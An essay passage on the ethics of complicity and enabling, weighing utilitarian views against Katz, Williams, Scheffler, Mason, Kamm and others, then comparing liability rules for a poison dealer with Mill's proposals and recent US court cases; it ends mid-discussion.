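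A utilitarian would object that the 1 unit does not stand for any loss of well-being, because the enslaved children are no better off if Carla refuses the dress. If the difference in price is £40, giving £40 to a group that frees enslaved children may do them some good. Refusing the dress does them none, because the shop will sell it to somebody else. In the first version, the utilitarian agrees with Katz, though the utilitarian's reason is that Carla can buy the fair-trade dress at no extra cost and may help the people who make it.

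Katz adds other reasons for Carla not to buy. If she is firmly opposed to slavery, paying for slave-made goods undermines her integrity. Julia Driver has suggested that people who get used to making small contributions to wrongs may become indifferent and go on to make larger ones. Utilitarians can accept both points as far as they affect how people live and act. Katz's most interesting suggestion is that the purchase shows disrespect to the people who made the dress. The contribution is larger when a shop assistant sells a knife to a man who has made it fairly plain that he is about to go on a stabbing spree. The assistant helps to cause the stabbings and also fails to take the victims seriously, and that failure would remain even if the customer changed his mind.

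Katz argues that Carla's purchase can disrespect the enslaved dressmakers even though they will never know about it. She may belong to Students against Sweatshops and have worked out that her purchase changes nothing, but Katz thinks that however much respect she shows the dressmakers in other ways, she could still show them a little more by not buying. He concludes that such a purchase is more like an offence than a clear wrong, and that buying from firms that do wrong is often permissible, all things considered.

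A utilitarian can agree that the purchase may reveal how little Carla cares, and can blame her for that. But if she cares a great deal and has correctly calculated the consequences, the utilitarian has nothing to blame her for, except perhaps that other shoppers may copy her. Katz would still find a small fault in what she did, so they disagree, though about something both regard as minor.

The clerk is easier to criticise than Carla. He knows the details of the fraud, works on it for a salary, and is probably one of the few people who could prove it. Even if nothing he could do would help the pensioners, most of us will still think he should have had no part in it. A utilitarian can say that this reaction is useful, since people in his position are usually too quick to decide they are powerless. That may explain why we have the reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken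 in the rare case where he really is powerless. On this point the rival view fits ordinary judgement better.

### Feeding a warlord to reach the starving

Lepora and Goodin developed their account partly with humanitarian work in mind. Suppose an aid agency sends 100 lorries of food to a famine area, and a warlord who controls the road takes ten. The food from the other 90 keeps alive 5,000 people who would otherwise have starved. The food the warlord takes lets his soldiers stay in the field, and they kill 20 villagers who would otherwise have lived. The agency foresaw all this, and there was no other road.

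Nearly everyone thinks the agency should send the lorries. Lepora and Goodin agree, but as *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains, they think the agency still does something wrong by contributing to the warlord's crimes. They think it should recognise that the lesser evil is still an evil, rather than deny that it does anything wrong "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". Katz reports that they think an accomplice always has "a moral case to answer", even when there is a good answer.

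Utilitarians agree with their remark about pure intentions. The agency knowingly helped the soldiers, and wanting only to feed people does not cancel the harm. But utilitarians have a different reason for denying that the agency did wrong, which is that every alternative was much worse. The 20 deaths count fully against sending the lorries, and the 5,000 lives saved outweigh them. If the warlord's share had prolonged a war and so caused 6,000 deaths, the agency ought to have stayed away. On this view, there is no separate wrongdoing to weigh once we have counted the deaths.

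This view need not be cold towards the villagers, because the agency still has reason to bargain the warlord down from ten lorries to five, to look for another road next year, and to help the families of the dead where this does more good than sending more food. An agency that described its work as blameless might soon stop counting the warlord's victims, so utilitarians can recommend the honesty that Lepora and Goodin ask for. They can also warn against too much guilt, because an agency that is anxious to avoid complicity may withdraw and leave 5,000 people to starve.

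The remaining dispute is whether the agency owes the villagers anything because it was complicit. Suppose the soldiers had killed nobody, but the lorries had killed 20 villagers in road accidents that the agency foresaw equally well. For a utilitarian, the agency has the same reasons to express regret and help the families in both cases, unless the effects differ. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it has something extra to answer for when the warlord's soldiers do the killing. It is not obvious that the families should agree. A woman whose son was killed by a lorry could fairly ask why the agency thinks it owes more to a neighbour whose son was shot by somebody else.

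## Whether utilitarianism makes each person answerable for too much

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams objected that utilitarians ask too much of everybody, because they must hold people as answerable for wrongs they could have prevented as for wrongs they commit. Critics who think complicity is a distinct kind of wrong object instead that utilitarians ask too little of a clerk whose refusal would change nothing.

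### From the value of outcomes to negative responsibility

Williams directed his argument at consequentialists in general. It has four steps.

1. Consequentialists place value ultimately in states of affairs, meaning ways the world might be.
2. What matters about an act is therefore which state of affairs comes about if somebody does it, and which comes about if they don't.
3. It makes no difference to this comparison how the act leads to the result. In particular, it doesn't matter whether the result depends on another person's choice.
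4. So people are just as responsible for what they allow, or fail to prevent, as for what they bring about themselves.

The conclusion is the doctrine of negative responsibility. The third step covers enablers, because Williams holds that the consequences of a person's act include what others do because that person gave them the chance. Suppose the dealer sells the farmer a tin of poison, a neighbour sees the farmer stir it into his brother's soup and says nothing, and the brother dies. Each of the three could have prevented the death by acting differently, and a consequentialist who compares outcomes finds the same death in all three comparisons.

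Williams used "responsible" to mean only that people deciding what to do must give the same weight to harms they could prevent as to harms they would cause. A utilitarian can accept this and still blame the farmer far more than the neighbour, since the farmer wanted his brother dead and is more likely to kill again. "Just as responsible" is shocking partly because it can be heard as "just as guilty", which utilitarians need not say.

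The doctrine also extends a familiar idea about impartiality. Many people who are not consequentialists think I can't justify taking a benefit merely by saying that it would go to *me*. Williams saw consequentialists as applying the same idea to producing results, so the fact that *I* would be the killer is no reason against a killing. He thought this gave their view a high-minded appeal, and that the high-mindedness was part of what was wrong with it.

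### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he is not too keen on them himself, but that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. The older man admits that he made the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

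Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he wanders into a small town's square, where soldiers have tied twenty Indian villagers to a wall. Their captain explains that, after protests against the government, he picked these villagers at random to be shot as a warning. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If he does, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can see that if he tried to seize a gun, the soldiers would kill everybody, including him. The captives understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

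Utilitarians will say that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. George would be an enabler, since his research would help others to use terrible weapons, but if he refused, a more dangerous enabler would take his place. Jim would kill somebody himself to stop Pedro from killing more. Williams conceded that stories like these leave things out. George seems to have only two options, and Jim's story begins too late for us to ask how he got there.

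### What Williams thought was wrong

Williams thought utilitarians were wrong about George but probably right about Jim, although people often remember both cases as ones where utilitarians get the answer wrong. His complaint about Jim's case was that utilitarians find the answer too easily. Even someone who thinks Jim should shoot might doubt that this is *obviously* what he should do.

This complaint is not very damaging by itself. A surgeon may find it obvious that a patient will die unless she amputates his leg, and still dread telling him. Utilitarians can also want Jim to hesitate, because a man who could shoot a stranger without a qualm would be dangerous in other situations. Marshall (2025), in *The Meaning of Integrity*, interprets Williams as making the stronger claim that it is *rational* for Jim to feel torn even when a moral system gives a clear answer. On this reading, Jim's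 reluctance reflects a real reason against shooting, which remains even though shooting would save more lives.

The reason has to do with integrity. Marshall explains that Williams used the word for lasting motives of one's own from which one decides what to do. Nearly everybody has integrity in this sense, whereas in ordinary speech the word means being honest and sticking to one's principles. The motives that matter most are commitments, such as George's opposition to chemical weapons. Unlike a wish for a bigger house, commitments are judgements about right and wrong.

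Williams began by observing that people rarely become happy by pursuing happiness, which utilitarians should accept. People have to care about other things, such as a friend, a career or a cause. But a utilitarian must give their own commitments no more weight than anyone else's, and give them up whenever that would increase total satisfaction. Whether it would depends on what other people want. George ought to work on weapons partly because a rival is keen to. If the rival had preferred a different career and nobody else had wanted the job, George might have been right to refuse it. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to abandon something he has built his life around because other people's plans have changed which choice produces the most satisfaction. In his view, this would make the man a channel for everyone's projects and alienate him from his own actions.

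A utilitarian can reply that George need not think this way, because maximising well-being is a standard for judging acts, not a method of deciding. Perhaps the world goes better if chemists have firm convictions about weapons and don't recalculate with every job offer. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, a page of online notes, gives Williams's answer to this sort of defence. If George's opposition to the weapons disappears as soon as he checks it against total well-being, it was never very deep. The utilitarian can hope that George won't check, but is then encouraging him to have a conviction while holding that he does wrong by acting on it. That position is consistent but uncomfortable.

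However, a deep conviction can also be terrible. George's rival might have devoted his life to giving his country the deadliest weapons in the world. He certainly should give up that work because of what the weapons do to people, even if his commitment is at least as deep as George's. So the depth of a commitment can't settle whether to act on it, and Williams did not say that it could. He wanted people to try to understand their strongest reactions before discounting them or including them in a utilitarian calculation. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell George what to say to his children, who will bear much of the hardship if he refuses the job.

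### The charge of squeamishness

A utilitarian might tell Jim that it would be self-indulgent to let nineteen people die so that he can keep his hands clean. Williams thought this appeal was powerful but not an argument. If Jim's reluctance is just an unpleasant feeling, it weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim is reluctant because he thinks shooting this man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken. The utilitarian is only inviting him to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, and if he already did, he wouldn't need persuading.

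Some utilitarians count George's or Jim's distress among the bad effects of the act they recommend. Williams argued that counting such distress could also lead them to recommend expelling a harmless minority. Suppose a million prejudiced people each lose one unit of well-being because they know that a minority of 1,000 lives among them, and expulsion would take 900 units from each member of the minority. Expulsion would then produce a gain of a million units and a loss of 900,000. A utilitarian could avoid recommending expulsion by refusing to count distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But George's distress at taking the job is of this kind, so it wouldn't count either.

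Most utilitarians would probably still count everybody's distress, and point out that a country that has expelled one unpopular minority will soon consider expelling another. That is a good reason to expect expulsion to do more harm than the figures include, although the conclusion still depends on how many people are prejudiced and how badly they suffer. Counting everybody's distress also keeps George's misery in the calculation. But as Williams said, that is only one man's misery, and counting Jim's own distress would make no difference in his case.

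Jim can also test his reaction without becoming a utilitarian. Williams himself asked how far a powerful objection to killing people is an objection to their *being killed*. If Jim is horrified that an innocent man will die, refusing will not help that man, because Pedro will shoot him anyway. That leaves Jim's horror at being the one who does it. The relatives of the other nineteen could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it," and it is hard to think of a reply that should satisfy them.

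### Whether negative responsibility is the trouble

*Preliminary objection to Williams* reports that John Harris, in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974), and Nancy Davis, in 1980, found nothing wrong with negative responsibility itself. It adds that negative responsibility may be a natural way to think, since we naturally try to stop somebody who is about to do evil.

Suppose a lodger sees his landlord carrying a can of petrol towards a flat where a family is asleep. He could save them with one telephone call, but he does nothing. Hardly anyone would excuse him on the ground that the landlord lit the fire. This supports Harris up to a point, but it shows only that people are responsible for *some* harms they fail to prevent. Under the doctrine, they are just as responsible for harms they fail to prevent as for harms they cause, yet most people think the landlord is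 worse than the lodger.

In a later book, Harris attacked the view that killing and letting die differ morally. One way to defend his position is to make the lodger as malicious as the landlord. Suppose the lodger hates the family, hopes they will burn, and has bought his own petrol in case the landlord loses his nerve. He now seems about as bad as the landlord, although he only sat and listened to the radio. This suggests that much of the original difference between the two men lay in what they wanted and were prepared to do.

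The notes suggest that Williams objected to the way utilitarians demand negative responsibility, from an impartial viewpoint in which George's own view of his life has no special authority, and not to negative responsibility itself. This fits Williams's view that Jim could not properly tell the captive villagers that their fate was none of his business. But Williams added that although Pedro's killing twenty people might be the outcome of Jim's refusal, Jim would not have *made* Pedro do it, and the captain would be lying if he said, "You leave me with no alternative." Williams therefore stopped short of Hart and Honoré's voluntary intervention principle, on which a free and informed choice to kill would break the causal connection between Jim's refusal and the deaths.

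### Permission to favour one's own projects

Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. Scheffler found it deeply plausible that people may always do what would have the best results, but he denied that they always must. Ordinary morality also contains what he called agent-centred restrictions, which sometimes forbid people to do what would have the best results. He found these surprisingly hard to justify, so he explored "hybrid" theories that include the permission but not the restrictions.

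Suppose that if George took the job, his family and the possible victims of the weapons would gain 50 units, and George would lose 20 from doing work he hates. An act utilitarian would tell him to accept, for a net gain of 30. But if he is permitted to count his own loss at three times its size, it comes to 60, which outweighs the gain of 50, so he may refuse. Jim would save nineteen lives, which at 2,000 units each come to 38,000. If he would lose 500 units by shooting, he could refuse only if he were permitted to count that loss at more than 76 times its size. So a moderate permission lets George, but not Jim, refuse, roughly in line with Williams's verdicts.

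A permission to give one's own interests much more weight than other people's could let a dealer make sales that do more expected harm than good. When one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, each sale leaves other people worse off by an expected 10.1 units. A dealer who earns 1 unit per sale, and may count that profit at eleven times its size, would be free to sell. Shelly Kagan and others raised the general problem that such a permission seems to let people harm others for gain as well as refuse to help them, and Scheffler later modified the permission in response. An obvious repair is to let people give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to help, but not when deciding whether to do harm. We would then have to know which kind of decision the dealer faces, and philosophers disagree about how to classify enabling.

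A permission may also be the wrong thing to offer George, who thinks it would be wrong to take the job, not merely that he may turn it down. A hybrid theorist has to say that George is mistaken. George W. Harris (1989), in *Integrity and agent centered restrictions*, argued that only a theory with restrictions can account for integrity. Marshall objects that Scheffler misread Williams, who found it offensive that George should deliberate as if his opposition to the weapons mattered only as much as it would to an impartial observer. Williams's main complaint was not that utilitarians ask for too much sacrifice, since George would gain a salary by doing what they recommend. This is convincing as an account of Williams, but it doesn't count against the permission as an answer to people who simply find utilitarianism too demanding.

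### What people can be responsible for

In her 2015 paper, Mason suggests that Williams's complaint may rest on her Responsibility Constraint. She argues that an account of right action must allow that people could reasonably be held responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. If someone sees through a telescope that a stranger is drowning miles away, no sensible theorist says that they ought to teleport to the pond. People usually explain this by saying that "ought" implies "can", but Mason thinks the slogan is too vague. If the only way to save the stranger were to beat the chess champion Karpov, nearly anyone *could* move the pieces to the winning squares, but they wouldn't know which squares those were.

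Consequentialists who adopt the prospective view already accept the constraint in this weak form, since they leave out effects that nobody could foresee. Mason asks whether the constraint rules out anything more. She points out that we can read Williams as saying that utilitarian demands would damage George, or that they are like the demand to teleport, because following them would not be a proper exercise of George's agency. She doesn't claim that Williams was right about how far the constraint reaches, but she thinks it applies at least to Jim's case, because the captain is coercing him.

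Mason argues that the captain has arranged Jim's reasons so that refusing would be crazy. The captain has dominated Jim's will, so shooting would not be Jim's own act in the way that responsibility requires. If Jim can't be responsible for how he responds to the offer, the constraint implies that his response is neither right nor wrong. But it is still much better for nineteen people to live than for all twenty to die, so Mason concludes that if Jim refused, he would act unreasonably but not wrongly.

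Mason compares this to prudence. On one fairly plausible view, people who neglect their own health have good reasons to stop but do nothing morally wrong. Jim's motives can still make him a bad person. Mason would call him somewhat bad if he refused out of cowardice, and very bad if he refused as revenge on the villagers for some old slight. If he could not bring himself to kill anyone, she would not call him bad at all. She admits that her use of "wrong" is narrow and a little odd, and calls the argument a "philosophical fix".

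Mason says that coercion requires overwhelming reasons, not just a slight balance of them, and this has a strange consequence. Suppose the captain threatens only to have two captives slapped unless Jim slaps one. Refusing would not be crazy, so Jim's agency is intact, and a consequentialist can say that he would be wrong to refuse. But the same consequentialist cannot say this when nineteen lives depend on Jim's answer. Mason could answer that refusing would be far more unreasonable when lives are at stake, and that this is the criticism that counts. But if so, utilitarians lose little by calling the refusal wrong, as they would have done anyway.

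### Kamm on the captain

Frances Kamm argues that the captain is responsible for the death if Jim accepts his offer. McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, explains her view with two versions of the case. In Offer, the captain invites Jim to shoot one captive, much as before. In Scan, the captain says nothing, but Jim, watching from a distance, learns from an infallible brain scanner that the captain will release nineteen people if somebody else kills one first. Kamm thinks that in Offer the captain is completely responsible for the killing, meaning that he alone is to blame and liable to be punished or to pay compensation. In Scan, Jim keeps some responsibility. She concludes that shooting is "more permissible" in Offer, and that collaborating with evil can be morally better than acting on one's own.

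McMahan objects that Kamm gives no principle for cases where it is unclear whether Jim or the captain started the plan. For example, the captain might overhear Jim muttering about whether to shoot somebody, and only then think of making the offer. McMahan also imagines Jim with a cheaper scanner. It shows that the captain would release nineteen now, that he would probably make an offer if Jim approached him, and that he is getting irritable and may soon release fewer. On Kamm's view, Jim has a reason to walk over and wait for an offer. By waiting, he would risk a second person's life in order to have somebody else to blame for the first death.

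In another of McMahan's examples, Jim knows that twenty people will die unless he kills one of them, but doesn't know whether the threat comes from soldiers or from a natural event. McMahan thinks that Jim would be permitted to save the nineteen from a natural event. Nobody thinks that natural harms are more important to prevent than equally bad wrongs, so Jim may act without finding out where the threat comes from. The example is also awkward for Mason, because on her view Jim's refusal might be wrong if a landslide threatened the villagers, but merely unreasonable if the captain did.

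Mason objects that we would lose very little by replacing Kamm's talk of responsibility with the claim that the captain acts wrongly and Jim acts less wrongly, or not wrongly at all. If so, the captain's responsibility can't explain why Jim may shoot, because calling the captain responsible is largely another way of saying that Jim may.

In Kamm's other example, which is closer to everyday enabling, a lawyer evicts a poor tenant for a landlord who has a legal right to evict but morally ought not to. Kamm holds that the lawyer can act permissibly and that the responsibility passes to the landlord. McMahan agrees that we may be unable to blame the lawyer, but thinks this is because his professional role excuses him. He argues that the landlord's right means only that others may not stop the eviction. It doesn't make the eviction permissible, so the landlord has no permission to pass on to the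 lawyer, who could return the fee and resign.

McMahan's account is better, if only because Kamm's would appeal so much to people who want an excuse. McMahan mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which some participants hesitated to do what they believed would seriously harm an innocent person, but went on when the experimenter told them that the responsibility was his. A utilitarian can reply that if the harm had been real, the victim would have suffered just as much whoever took the blame.

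### Teachers, road builders and everyone else

Nearly everything useful helps somebody to do wrong. A chemistry teacher may teach 3,000 pupils over a career, and one of them may build a bomb. A new road makes it easier for both ambulances and burglars to reach a village. If people must count the wrongs they make possible as heavily as those they commit, it can seem that nobody may safely teach, build or lend anything.

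Utilitarians can easily answer this worry because they also count the good that these acts make possible. Suppose each pupil gains 20 units from learning chemistry and the bomb does 10,000 units of harm. The lessons then do about 60,000 units of good, six times as much as the harm. The teacher should still leave out a demonstration that pupils hardly need if doing so would halve the risk of a bomb. Most enablers only have to take modest precautions of this kind.

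The worry is harder to answer for wrongs in which a person has no part. Suppose the pesticide dealer now checks every customer, but a shop in the next town doesn't. Spending a Sunday trying to persuade its owner to do the same would give the dealer a 1% chance of preventing a poisoning, and that chance is worth 20 units. A Sunday at home is worth 5 units to the dealer, so the dealer ought to go. The same will be true of another shop the following Sunday. Williams called this an apparently boundless obligation to improve the world. He thought it needed some answer, but that it would be bad faith for people to reply that their only responsibilities were those of their roles.

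Utilitarians can say that a dealer who never rests will soon be unable to help anyone. That justifies some Sundays at home, but only until the dealer has recovered enough to do more good by going out. They can add, as Sidgwick does, that nobody should blame a dealer who does more than most people and still falls short of the best. Scheffler's permission to give one's own interests extra weight would let the dealer stay at home if the dealer counted the loss of a Sunday at more than four times its size. Mason suggests that people who find consequentialism too demanding may be assuming a limit to what anyone can be responsible for. But she doesn't know whether a good argument for such a limit exists, and she expects consequentialists to keep thinking that we can be responsible for foreseeable effects on distant strangers.

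If we excuse the dealer from going, someone in the next town has a slightly higher chance of being poisoned, and that person might reasonably think the dealer should give up a Sunday to prevent it. Still, most people believe that dealers owe more to those who might die from their own tins than to those who might die from someone else's. Utilitarians can explain most of this belief, because refusing a sale is quick and usually works, while persuading a rival takes all day and usually fails. If both took the same time and effort and were equally likely to work, utilitarians would have to say that the dealer has equally strong reasons to do either. This conflicts with common sense, though dealers will seldom face a choice so evenly balanced.

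### Duties set by threats

If the right act depends on what other people will do, wrongdoers can change which act is right by making threats. Suppose a gang tells the dealer that it will murder five people unless he sells it a tin to use to poison one person. Selling to the gang would have been wrong before the threat, but an act utilitarian will now tell him to sell if he is sure that the gang would carry it out.

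In *Moral Coercion* (2014), Saba Bazargan-Forward, then publishing as Saba Bazargan, calls this kind of pressure "moral coercion". A villain leaves someone with a choice between two harms to other people, expecting the victim's conscience to lead them to choose the lesser harm, which is the one the villain wants. Bazargan-Forward calls the tactic "hacking" a person's aims, because people would achieve those aims better if they didn't hold them. If everyone knew that the dealer cared nothing for strangers, the gang would have had no reason to threaten the five.

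Other people's conduct can change our duties, and a moral theory is not at fault for saying so. If a neighbour collapses, the people next door ought to call an ambulance, and if somebody breaks into the neighbour's house, they ought to call the police. On most views, threats can also create duties. Bazargan mentions a villain who will kill an innocent person unless someone pays a thousand dollars, and many non-utilitarians would say that a rich person ought to pay. Utilitarianism is distinctive in holding that a terrible enough threat could make any act right. People who believe, like Gewirth, that some rights hold whatever the consequences will reject utilitarianism for that reason, and they must then accept whatever the villain does next.

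Bazargan takes a position between the two. He thinks people can have a duty to give in to moral coercion but may still be liable to compensate those they harm, because, unlike Mason, he denies that being coerced in itself reduces their responsibility. He also thinks the lesser harm should weigh more heavily than usual, because the villain's intentions show in the act of the person who gives in. Utilitarians have no reason to add this weight, and if it were large, the dealer might have to let two hostages die to avoid helping to kill one person.

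A utilitarian may still refuse to give in if refusing would discourage future threats. In Williams's story, the captain was going to shoot the villagers anyway, so Jim's refusal would probably not deter him. But suppose the captain enjoys making the offer so much that he arrests twenty more people each time a visitor arrives, and would stop for good if one visitor refused. If Jim refuses, twenty people die; if he accepts, one dies now and another dies each time a later visitor accepts. Refusal is therefore better only if it prevents more than nineteen further rounds, and few small towns have that many visitors like Jim.

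## Rules for suppliers, lenders and helpers

Jim's refusal probably won't change how the captain behaves, but shopkeepers, lenders and clerks face similar choices so often that wrongdoers can plan around what such people usually do. Rule utilitarians therefore ask which rule about enabling would have the best results if people widely followed it.

Judging helpers by general rules can give different results from judging each act separately. An act utilitarian cannot condemn a clerk who prepares certificates for worthless bonds if a colleague would have done the same work that afternoon. But if clerks in general refused to work on frauds they knew about, the directors would have to fill in the certificates themselves and would cheat fewer pensioners. A rule against such work therefore has good results, even when one clerk's obedience makes no difference.

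Rules can also take account of mistakes, such as when lenders wrongly feel sure that a race is safe. Suppose dealers think that a known poisoner they turned away would just go to the shop across the road. If they are wrong one time in ten, a rule that let them sell would cause an average loss of 200 units per sale.

### Four rules and one dealer

Suppose someone uses a tin from the dealer's shop to poison a person. The poisoner is answerable whatever the rule, but there are at least four possible rules about the dealer:

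- Purpose rule: the dealer is answerable only for meaning the poisoning to happen.
- Knowledge rule: the dealer is answerable for knowing what the buyer planned.
- Avoidance rule: the dealer is answerable for knowing, or for deliberately not finding out.
- Full-payment rule: the dealer is always answerable.

To compare them, let "answerable" mean paying for the full 2,000 units of harm. Suppose the dealer earns 1 unit per sale and cares only about profit, one buyer in 1,000 is a poisoner, and a perfect check costs half a unit per customer.

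Under the knowledge rule, a dealer who never checks customers pays nothing and earns 1 unit per customer. A dealer who checks refuses the poisoners and earns 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 units per customer, so it is more profitable not to check. Under the full-payment rule, a dealer who never checks expects to pay 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 units per sale and so loses 1 unit per customer. A dealer who checks still earns 0.499, so checking becomes the more profitable choice.

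The dealer would buy any perfect check that cost less than about 2 units, raising the price of a tin if necessary. If the check cost 3 units, the dealer would sell without it and pay for the occasional poisoning. The duty to find out requires the same choices, because a perfect check is also worth 2 units.

| Rule | Sells to a known poisoner? | Reads a suspicious letter? | Buys the routine check? |
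| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge | No | No | No |
| Avoidance | No | Yes | No |
| Full payment | No | Yes | Yes |

The avoidance rule, which resembles the test in *Global-Tech*, gives the dealer a reason to open the letter in the drawer. It doesn't encourage routine checks, because a dealer with no particular suspicion about a customer isn't avoiding anything. The purpose rule doesn't reward ignorance, because knowledge alone doesn't make the dealer liable, but it also gives a dealer who cares only about profit no reason to act on what he knows.

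The routine check is worth having because it adds an expected 1.5 units of well-being per customer. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), makes the general point that companies have no incentive to reduce harms to outsiders while the harmful activity is profitable, and that tort law can give them one by letting victims sue for compensation, which moves the cost to the company.

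### What full payment costs

The full-payment rule has a serious defect, because the dealer pays for all the harm but receives only a small part of the good. Suppose the only check available is the weaker one, which flags half the poisoners and a fifth of honest buyers. Only about one flagged customer in 400 is a poisoner, so the dealer ought to serve them all. But each sale to a flagged customer would bring in 1 unit of profit and cost the dealer an expected 5 units in compensation, so the dealer turns them all away. Honest buyers then lose about twice as much well-being as the refusals save. In theory the dealer could charge flagged customers 5 units extra, but few people would keep using a shop that charged them more because they looked suspicious.

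A single payment of 2,000 could close a small shop. A village shop that sells 400 tins a year makes 400 units of profit and supplies a poisoner about once every two and a half years. The payment would take five years' profit. If the shop closes and the farmers go without, they and their neighbours lose about 3,200 units of net benefit a year. The shop could buy insurance and add 2 units to the price of a tin to cover the premium, and an honest buyer would still gain 8. But it may not find an insurer who can tell a careful village shop from a careless one.

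A dealer may also have too little money for the threat of payment to deter careless sales. Someone whose shop and savings are worth 500 units can lose only 500, however many people die. The expected payment then falls from 2 units per sale to 0.5, so the dealer will refuse a check that costs 0.6 and would prevent 2 units of expected harm. Compulsory insurance can correct this if insurers charge less to shops that check. Otherwise, insured dealers have even less reason to check.

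Many of these problems disappear if the dealer pays only for skipping a precaution that was worth taking. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test, a dealer who skips the half-unit check is negligent. A village shop for which the check would cost 3 units is not, and neither is a dealer who sells to the flagged customers in the example above. However, a court has to estimate the share of poisoners and the cost of checking, whereas under the full-payment rule only the dealer has to. Victims also bear the loss when a careful dealer still sells to a poisoner.

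I think the negligence standard is better for most enablers, because most of them cannot charge for the good they do. If the chemistry teacher had to pay for the damage done by the one pupil who built a bomb, no sensible person would take the job, though the lessons do six times as much good as harm. A friend who lends a car usually gets only thanks, so if lenders always had to pay for the harm borrowers cause, they would stop lending even to people who really did need to visit their mothers in hospital. It is reasonable to hold lenders responsible if they knew about the race, or if they suspected it and could have found out by asking one question.

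Not everyone who should pay compensation should also be blamed. A utilitarian can support making a chemical company pay in full because it can insure itself and raise its prices, and still think it pointless to blame a director who took every sensible precaution. Punishment needs a stricter rule than compensation, because prison does much more harm than having to pay and doesn't help the victim's family.

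### Mill and the sale of poisons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that if people bought poison only to commit murder, it would be right to ban it. He added that people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and that any restriction on murderers would also affect these other buyers. He treated such restrictions as infringing the buyer's liberty, not the seller's, so he gave no special weight to a dealer's wish to trade without inconvenience.

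Mill was wary of preventive laws because he thought governments could abuse a power to prevent crime more easily than a power to punish it, since almost any freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier. He still thought that an official, or anyone else, could stop a person who was plainly preparing to commit a crime.

He had no objection to making sellers label poison, since any buyer would want to know that a thing is poisonous. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, which would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. He preferred making sellers keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact type and quantity of poison, and the purpose the buyer gave when asked. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Parliament had already imposed similar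 rules on sales of arsenic in 1851.

Mill gave no figures, but we can use the dealer's numbers to see why a utilitarian might agree with him. Suppose a register burdens each customer by 0.1 units and deters half the poisoners, while requiring a doctor's certificate burdens each customer by 3 units and stops all of them.

| Policy | Expected value per customer |
| --- | --- |
| Ban | 0 |
| Certificate for every buyer | 6.99 |
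| No restriction | 7.99 |
| Register | 8.89 |

The certificate saves more lives than the register but is worse than doing nothing, because 999 honest buyers in every 1,000 have to pay for it. The ranking would change if one buyer in 100 were a poisoner. The certificate would then be worth 6.9 units per customer, while the trade under the register would do slightly more harm than good because so many poisoners would remain.

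A register also avoids the difficulty of proving what was in the dealer's mind. Under the knowledge rule, a court has to find out what the dealer knew, and under the avoidance rule, it has to find out why the dealer did not know more. With a register, an inspector only has to check whether the book is up to date. Because the law makes the dealer question every customer, the questions no longer seem like an accusation. The register mostly deters the buyer, who knows that a detective may one day read the entry. It will do little to stop a poisoner who gives a false name or doesn't care about getting caught.

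Mill was much less sure about enablers whose customers harm only themselves. He thought the law must tolerate gambling, but asked whether it could still punish someone for keeping a gambling house. He saw considerable force in the case for punishment, since the keeper makes a living by encouraging what the state may reasonably think is bad for people. But he would not decide whether this justified the "moral anomaly" of punishing the accessory when the principal must go free. This doubt does not help poison dealers, because the law can punish customers who use the poison for murder. Mill's remarks on alcohol are more relevant to these dealers. He held that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil that justified restrictions on them, although the trade itself was indispensable.

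### What courts have chosen

Lawyers have not settled on one of the four rules either. Capps (2024) reports in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* that scholars and lawmakers still disagree about what state of mind makes one person responsible for another's crime, and whether the helper must have contributed causally to it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, adopts the purpose rule for accomplices. English judges have gone further. One wrote in a 1959 case that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he does not care whether the victim dies.

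In recent years the U.S. Supreme Court has stayed close to the purpose rule. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which an ISIS gunman killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a law that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had, at most, stood by. *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's concern that, without a limit to "truly culpable conduct", ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of what they sell.

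The Court contrasted the companies with Linda Hamilton, who lived with a burglar and kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. He killed a man during a break-in. Hamilton was not there and apparently knew nothing about it, but an appeals court had held her liable for the death because she knowingly helped with his property crimes and violence was a foreseeable result of them.

*Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to the dealer's case. Mexico has a single gun shop, but its government estimated that up to 90% of the guns found at its crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they supplied shops they knew were selling illegally to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun companies from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales.

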